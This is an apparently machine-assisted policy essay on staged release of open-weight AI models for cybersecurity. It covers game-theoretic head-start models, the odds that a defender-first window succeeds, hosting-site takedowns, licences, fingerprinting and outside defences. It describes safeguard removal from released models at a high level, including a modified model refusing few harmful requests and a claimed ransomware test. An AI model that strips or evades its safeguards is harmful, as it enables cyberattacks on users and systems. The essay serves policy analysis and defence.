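Publishing a model's weights some time after announcing it does not always give defenders a head start. Moonshot opened the hosted version of Kimi K3 to the public when it announced the model, and published the weights eleven days later. Attackers and defenders could therefore start using K3 on the same day, although Moonshot could monitor their use until the weights were out.

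### Why a deadline can help

Economists have studied a similar choice in software security. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu asked how long a coordinator who knows of a flaw should wait before publishing it. In their model, as summarised in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the coordinator sets a deadline and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists, while indefinite secrecy gives the vendor little reason to hurry. The best deadline is therefore long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make the vendor start work on it.

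Patching records fit this reasoning, since vendors given 120 days typically took slightly less. A fixed date for releasing weights could put similar pressure on defenders. Z.ai set such a date, while Anthropic said only, in its May update, that it hoped to release models of this class "in the near future", once it had stronger safeguards. But a deadline works best on vendors who have the staff to fix a flaw and are putting it off, and it does much less for volunteers who are already working as fast as they can.

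Landolt and colleagues argue that delayed disclosure helps only when attackers don't already know of the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out an exploit from it. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, because it lets many people search for the same flaws and can build an exploit from a patch within hours. They therefore turn to a different source of advantage, giving defenders a better model than attackers have.

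### Why a shared model may not help defenders

Landolt and colleagues model staged release as a game. An AI developer first decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers do. Defenders and attackers then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks.

Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its AI model determines the chance of success. Defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The patch then takes nine weeks to reach every machine. Attackers must find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. They can then attack every week, causing damage in proportion to the share of machines still unpatched.

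A step with a 26% chance of success each week takes an average of 1/0.26, or 3.8 weeks. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates, converted this way and added up, imply that attackers need about 7 weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders need about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If defenders get the model first and attackers have only the older Claude Opus 4.6, attackers need nearly 12 weeks, so defenders usually ship first.

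The full game gives these results:

| Defenders' model | Attackers' model | Attack frequency | Defenders' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.27 | −13.79 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 0.34 | −13.22 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | −9.47 |

In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, giving both attackers and defenders a much better AI model hardly changes defenders' welfare, while giving it to defenders alone cuts their losses by more than a quarter. They conclude that defenders benefit from the gap between the two sides' models, not from the general level of capability.

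Their explanation, that attackers finish first because they have fewer steps, does not hold for every model. By the same calculation, if both sides used GPT-4o, defenders would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and attackers would complete an exploit after about 39. Attackers get ahead only with the newer models, because the estimated chance of building an exploit rose faster than the chance of completing any other step.

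Those estimates are the weakest part of the paper. Nobody has measured a model's weekly chance of completing each step, so Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. To test how much the variation in its answers mattered, they drew 150 random sets of values for each pair of successive models. A head start of some length was best in 80 to 95% of the draws. But five roles played by one model can share the same mistakes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the variation in its answers.

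The best length for the head start is even less certain. It came to 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one, and it depends on the cost of delay. The paper has no data on that cost, and Landolt and colleagues picked a value from the range in which a limited delay is best.

The game also assumes that all defenders get the new model early and that attackers cannot get anything comparable until the developer releases it. Project Glasswing met neither condition. It started with about 50 partners. A 24-week head start beginning in April would have lasted until at least mid-September, and GLM-5.3 was public by then.

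### Whom a delay holds back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* drops the assumption that attackers must wait for a model's release. It considers three groups: skilled adversaries, opportunists and defenders. Skilled adversaries and defenders may find a substitute for a withheld model, for example by stealing weights or using a rival's release. Withholding the model delays only those who have not yet found a substitute.

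If members of a group find substitutes at a constant rate λ, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). The paper's illustrative base case assumes that skilled adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find one and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of skilled adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. A release then would newly equip a larger share of defenders than of skilled adversaries.

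Opportunists complicate this argument for release. They have few other routes to a comparable model, so they gain almost the full benefit from a public one. The paper therefore compares the total benefits and harms of four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
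| Defender-first window, then public weights | Fairly high misuse, but wide defensive use is valuable | 31.3% |
| Immediate release of weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values the paper allows. Widening or narrowing that range moves the share for hosted access between 7.7% and 32.3%. In the model, a substitute is also either adequate or useless, but GLM-5.2 seems to have matched Mythos at finding flaws before any open-weight model matched Mythos at exploiting them.

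The base case also assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and that this share stays constant. It may well fall once someone publishes a modified copy that runs on a home computer, because an opportunist then only needs to find and download it. A lower figure would strengthen the case for waiting.

In the base case, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. The paper warns against taking this as a recommendation, since the model capped the window at two years. The 1.72 years is also almost four times as long as the 24 weeks in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Both lengths depend on invented costs, so a developer can't use either to decide how long to wait.

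### The chance of finishing in time

A narrower calculation needs fewer assumptions. A defender-first window succeeds if a defender deploys protection before both the public release and an adversary's discovery of a substitute. Let m be the daily rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the daily rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t the window's length in days.

If both rates are constant and independent, the chance that a defender has not yet deployed by day u is e^(−mu), and the chance that the adversary has no substitute is e^(−su). The chance of a successful deployment around day u is therefore m × e^(−mu) × e^(−su) per day. Adding this up over the whole window gives

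P = ∫₀ᵗ m e^(−(m+s)u) du = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t)).

The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that the defender would win if there were no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Verizon's median of 43 days for fully fixing a known flaw gives m = ln 2/43, or 0.0161 a day. The eight-month lag from Lbath and colleagues, about 243 days, gives s = 1/243, or 0.0041 a day. With these rates, a 30-day window succeeds 36% of the time and a 90-day window 67%. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

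| Assumptions | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment median 43 days, substitute after 243 days on average | 20% | 36% | 67% | 80% |
| Substitute after 122 days | 19% | 34% | 59% | 66% |
| Deployment median 21.5 days | 35% | 59% | 85% | 89% |
| Deployment median 143 days | 6% | 13% | 30% | 54% |

In a short window, defenders' speed matters far more than adversaries'. Halving the time adversaries need lowers the chance that a 30-day window succeeds by 2 percentage points, while halving the time defenders need raises it by 23.

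The last row may be the most realistic for flaws that the new model discovers. Before anyone can install a fix, partners in a programme like Glasswing must find the flaw and get somebody to write a patch. If that takes 100 days, roughly what vendors need under a deadline, the total is about 143 days. The formula is still optimistic, because a process with several stages rarely finishes in the first few weeks. But Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so some fixes will arrive much sooner.

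The constant rate assumed for adversaries is also doubtful, because it allows a substitute to appear on the first day, whereas rival developers usually need months to catch up. If no substitute could appear during the window, the chances would rise slightly, to 38% for 30 days and 77% for 90. This objection doesn't apply to theft, because someone could steal the weights at any time.

The 243-day figure measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed one, so it is more relevant to a closed-model developer such as Anthropic than to an open-weight developer such as Z.ai. An open-weight developer that delays a release has to consider what adversaries can already use, including hosted closed models, and how soon the next comparable open model will appear, which could be in much less than eight months.

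### What a delay cannot protect

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. People who run the weights themselves can get around all three safeguards, as CAISI had noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

If Alibaba had given Qwen3.8-27B to defenders for 90 days before publishing it, a modified copy would probably still have appeared about a day after publication, as it did after the actual release. But defenders could have used those 90 days to patch software such as browsers, and those patches would have stayed in place after the model was published.

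A delay before release therefore gives people time to build defences outside the model. Developers should expect refusal training to fail on the day the weights appear. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. By that standard, a developer would base its decision to publish on how many machines have the fixes, and give little weight to how many flaws its partners had found.

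## What can be done after weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the saved copies. Hosting sites can still delete modified models, and developers can publish corrected versions or enforce their licences. Other people can protect whatever an attacker might target. These measures differ more in whom they reach than in how fast they work.

### Deleting modified models

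Deleting a modified model does not remove the repackaged copies under other people's accounts, and deleting those copies can leave further copies elsewhere. One account had published 936 repackaged copies, or 11% of all those 10a Labs counted. The account and its models later disappeared from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. 10a Labs says the models still exist as copies elsewhere. It does not say who deleted the account or how many copies remain, so the case does not show how much harder the models became to find.

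10a Labs argues that action against a few large repackagers would reduce availability more than similar action against people who modify models. Three accounts, including the deleted one, made 52% of the copies. Deleting those copies would make a smaller share of the models unavailable, because a model remains available as long as one copy does. If each copy independently had a 52% chance of coming from those three accounts, a model with two copies would have a 27% chance of losing both, and a model with three would have a 14% chance of losing them all. Other people could also replace the missing copies, since software does much of the conversion. One of the three accounts mostly converts ordinary models, so deleting it would also remove thousands of files unrelated to safeguard removal.

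Deleting a model sooner also prevents more downloads. Suppose a model's daily downloads halve every 30 days. Deleting it after a week would prevent 85% of its eventual downloads from that page, while deleting it after five weeks would prevent 45%. Even the quicker deletion fails if an early downloader reposts the file.

### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas' record of the company's terms. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. The terms also require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse before they post anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material.

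The policy does not clearly cover modified models. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for attacks. In early October 2026, five to six weeks after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Hugging Face took down a version whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Hugging Face may have taken less time than that to react, because someone first had to make and upload the version.

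The same uploader's other modified models stayed up, including another modified GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's account, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other uploaders that openly advertised hacking also stayed up. The creators of one claim they tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

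Enforcement has also been inconsistent for sexual images, where the rules are clearer. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, although its policy forbids sexual content created without consent.

If a site judges models by their names, uploaders have a reason to choose less conspicuous names. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says the software-hosting site considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says and which outside sites it links to. Reviewing this evidence takes more work per case than checking names, but is harder to evade by renaming a file.

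### Moving to another site

When one site deletes models, users may move them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people after payment processors pressed it to change its rules. Users organised an archive and reposted over 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its new copy.

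Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so the copies that 404 Media reported amount to roughly a tenth of them. The ban may have made most of the models harder to find, though users were still reposting them and may have kept others elsewhere. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave users time to save the files. A host that deletes first and explains afterwards would leave less time for copying, but would be somewhat less fair to uploaders who have broken no rule.

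### The case for leaving modified models online

The developer of the automatic removal software says that most demand for modified models comes from legitimate research. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that the security expert Alan Woodward sees obvious risks in distributing such models freely but accepts that they help professionals investigate software flaws. There is at least a commercial market for removing refusals from models. heise online (2026) reports that a start-up makes money from this work, and that the work helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse.

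In the best-documented defensive case, Hugging Face staff used GLM 5.2 in July after hosted models refused to help them analyse an attack on the company's own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes the model as open-weight, but does not describe it as modified. The incident supports having open weights, but does not show that defenders need public copies with refusals removed.

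Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of modified models do not outweigh the risks, according to 何. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusal works inside models, wants research into customising models without removing every safeguard. A security team could then have a model that discusses exploits but still refuses to help with biological weapons. This would meet much of the legitimate demand for modified models, but people could still remove the remaining safeguards.

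Deletion affects skilled users least, whether they are researchers or criminals, because they can modify a model themselves in minutes or hours. It mainly affects people who rely on copies that others have modified, including some researchers but also the casual misusers whom safeguards are most likely to stop.

### Corrected versions

OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o because it hosted the model. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. At that rate, each day of delay in withdrawing a faulty version would add about 100,000 downloads, many of them repeat downloads by the same users.

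The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that stopping downloads after release can still slow a model's spread. The developer can then publish a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete sooner.

A company that builds a product on the model has good reason to switch if the fault could harm its customers. It may still hesitate, because it would have to test the replacement and perhaps repeat its own training.

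People who chose a modified model to avoid refusals might switch to a more capable replacement, but they could then remove its refusals too. Releasing a replacement with ordinary refusal training may therefore give misusers a better model. Leaving dangerous material out of its training data would reduce that risk, because misusers would have to choose between an old model that can help with the dangerous subject and a newer one that is better at everything else. This would work slowly, since the old model stays useful until something better at the dangerous task appears.

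### Licences and legal notices

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but many developers choose licences that don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 leading models it examined used permissive licences, mostly ones written for open-source software. By definition, an open-source licence cannot restrict what people use the software for. Some developers have moved from restrictive licences to permissive ones. DeepSeek restricted how people could use V3 but released R1 under a permissive licence, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025). Willison reports that Meta made the same change in 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters.

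Even if a licence restricts use, the developer may lack the legal right to enforce it. Breaking a condition of a copyright licence can be copyright infringement, which gives the owner strong remedies. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because a training process, not a human author, creates them and because they serve a function. The developer would then have to rely on contract law. A contract normally binds only people who accepted it, and someone who downloads a reposted copy may never have accepted it.

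The legal risk of breaking a model's licence terms mostly deters people with a reputation and assets to lose, such as legitimate companies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) expects businesses to comply because of this risk, even though nobody knows whether the terms are enforceable. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the licence the first legal issue to consider.

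The known attempts at enforcement are notices, not court judgments. In March 2023, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a project for downloading its first LLaMA model, and other users' copies of that project. In May 2026, about six months after the automatic removal software came into wide use, a representative of Meta sent a legal notice to the project that produces it. The project deleted the modified Llama models under its control, according to Techyon, a website that summarised the project's statement. It also copied its code to a German site, planned more copies and began work on keeping its models available without depending on any one host.

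Some models were removed soon after Meta sent the notice, but only because the recipient was easy to identify and chose to comply. The notice did not delete other people's copies. Meta's licence allows it to end a user's rights and require deletion (ConductAtlas, *Llama Community License Agreement*, 2026), but Meta cannot check whether a user has deleted the model from a private computer.

An uploader who contests a copyright takedown can force the developer to decide whether to sue. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, once an uploader objects to a copyright complaint on Hugging Face, the complainant has 14 US business days to start legal action, or the site may restore the files. A developer unsure that copyright covers its weights might prefer not to test the question in court.

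The EU's AI Act, which does not depend on copyright, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall cannot delete copies on private computers.

The Act can also apply to someone who modifies a model. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that person generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes minutes or hours on one processor, far below that threshold.

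### Companies that run models for others

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, just as the host of a closed model can. Rules for such companies would matter most for very large models, because few people can run these at home and a criminal who wants to use a modified one is most likely to need a host.

These powers only make a difference if hosts use them. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in tests for the research group Epoch AI, and no host intervened, though the researchers had described the work as a security exercise. The UK AI Security Institute suggests "know your customer" checks, in which a company finds out who its users are and decides what access to give them. These checks could help a host distinguish a security firm from someone with no plausible reason to build exploits.

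Such duties would also cover businesses that sell access to modified models. 10a Labs describes one that offers 144 models, including mainstream closed models and models that do not refuse requests. A business like this needs customers and a way to take payments, so regulators and payment companies can put pressure on it. Neither can do much about a small model run on a laptop. Someone with more money can also rent bare processors and install a large model on them, and the rental company does not normally see the requests.

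### Tracing a modified model to its source

If a host could recognise which model an upload came from, it could find renamed copies without relying on the uploader's description, which is often missing. *modelDNA* (2026) says Hugging Face has about 2.9 million model repositories and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

The simplest check compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. It can recognise an exact copy on upload, but changing a single weight produces a different code. *modelDNA* therefore looks for similarities between the weights themselves. It lists at least ten papers in which signs of a model's origin survive changes such as further training or compression.

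*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for identifying a model from the internal activity linked to its refusals. The method identified the sources of 76 derivative models with high accuracy and still worked well after further training, compression and merging. However, it is vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training, so it is poorly suited to finding models whose refusals have been removed.

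False accusations are another difficulty, and *modelDNA* treats them as worse than missed matches. If a tool wrongly matched 0.1% of 2.9 million repositories, the result would be 2,900 false accusations. A host could use a match to prompt human review, but automatic deletion would need a much lower error rate.

The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though some people avoid leaving them. It thinks the main obstacle is building the methods into the sites that distribute models. Tracing a file also requires a copy of it, so an investigator who has only a phishing email cannot compare weights to identify the model that generated it.

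### Defences outside the model

Software patches are the clearest example of a defence that doesn't require finding the attacker's copy of the model. In the latest Qualys data, owners had fixed only 65% of vulnerable machines after 28 days, which is slow compared with safeguard removal, but each installed patch lasts.

Companies that make DNA to order can screen for biological threats by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening can stop an order even if a modified model helped design the experiment. It does not cover orders from companies that do not screen, or material obtained in another way, and it can miss a harmful sequence that does not resemble any on the company's lists.

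For abusive images, websites can compare uploads with the hashes of images that analysts have already identified. A newly generated image has no match until somebody finds and assesses it. The IWF's analysts assessed about two images a minute in their 2023 study, and a model can generate them far faster, so much of the sorting has to be automatic. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires many websites to remove an intimate image, including one made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Removing the image can limit its spread, but the harm has begun by the time the victim complains.

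### Which measures act soon enough

| Event or measure | Known timing | Whom it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard removal, for comparison | From within 90 minutes (Gemma 4) to 20 days (first good copy of Llama 3) after release | Anyone who can run the modified model |
| Deleting a modified model | 5 to 6 weeks after release, for one GLM-5.3 copy | People looking for it on that site |
| Legal notice | About 6 months after the removal software came into wide use | Identifiable people willing to comply |
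| Corrected model | Unknown | Users who want the correction |
| Software patch | 65% of vulnerable machines fixed 28 days after CISA listing | Anyone attacking the patched flaw |
| Removing an intimate image | Legal limit of 48 hours after a valid US request | People who would otherwise see or copy it |

None of these responses is likely to come before the first modified copy of a popular model. Deleting copies faster could still keep many casual users from finding one, especially in the days before others repackage it. A company that already screens its DNA orders does not have to react to the release at all. Defences like this mainly need to be in place before the model appears.

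In 2025, technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute said that two of the most important safety measures are leaving harmful material out of the training data and giving auditors full access to the model, so that they can measure what it could do after someone tampers with it. A developer has to do both before release. The institute called these judgements its best guesses and recommended combining several measures, since none guarantees safety.

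Developers differ in how they try to limit misuse. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss and tested a deliberately modified version before release. Microsoft has published models in its Phi family under open-source licences, with guidance that asks users to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. Filtering is harder to get around, because people who intend harm can ignore guidance but cannot easily add knowledge that a model never had.
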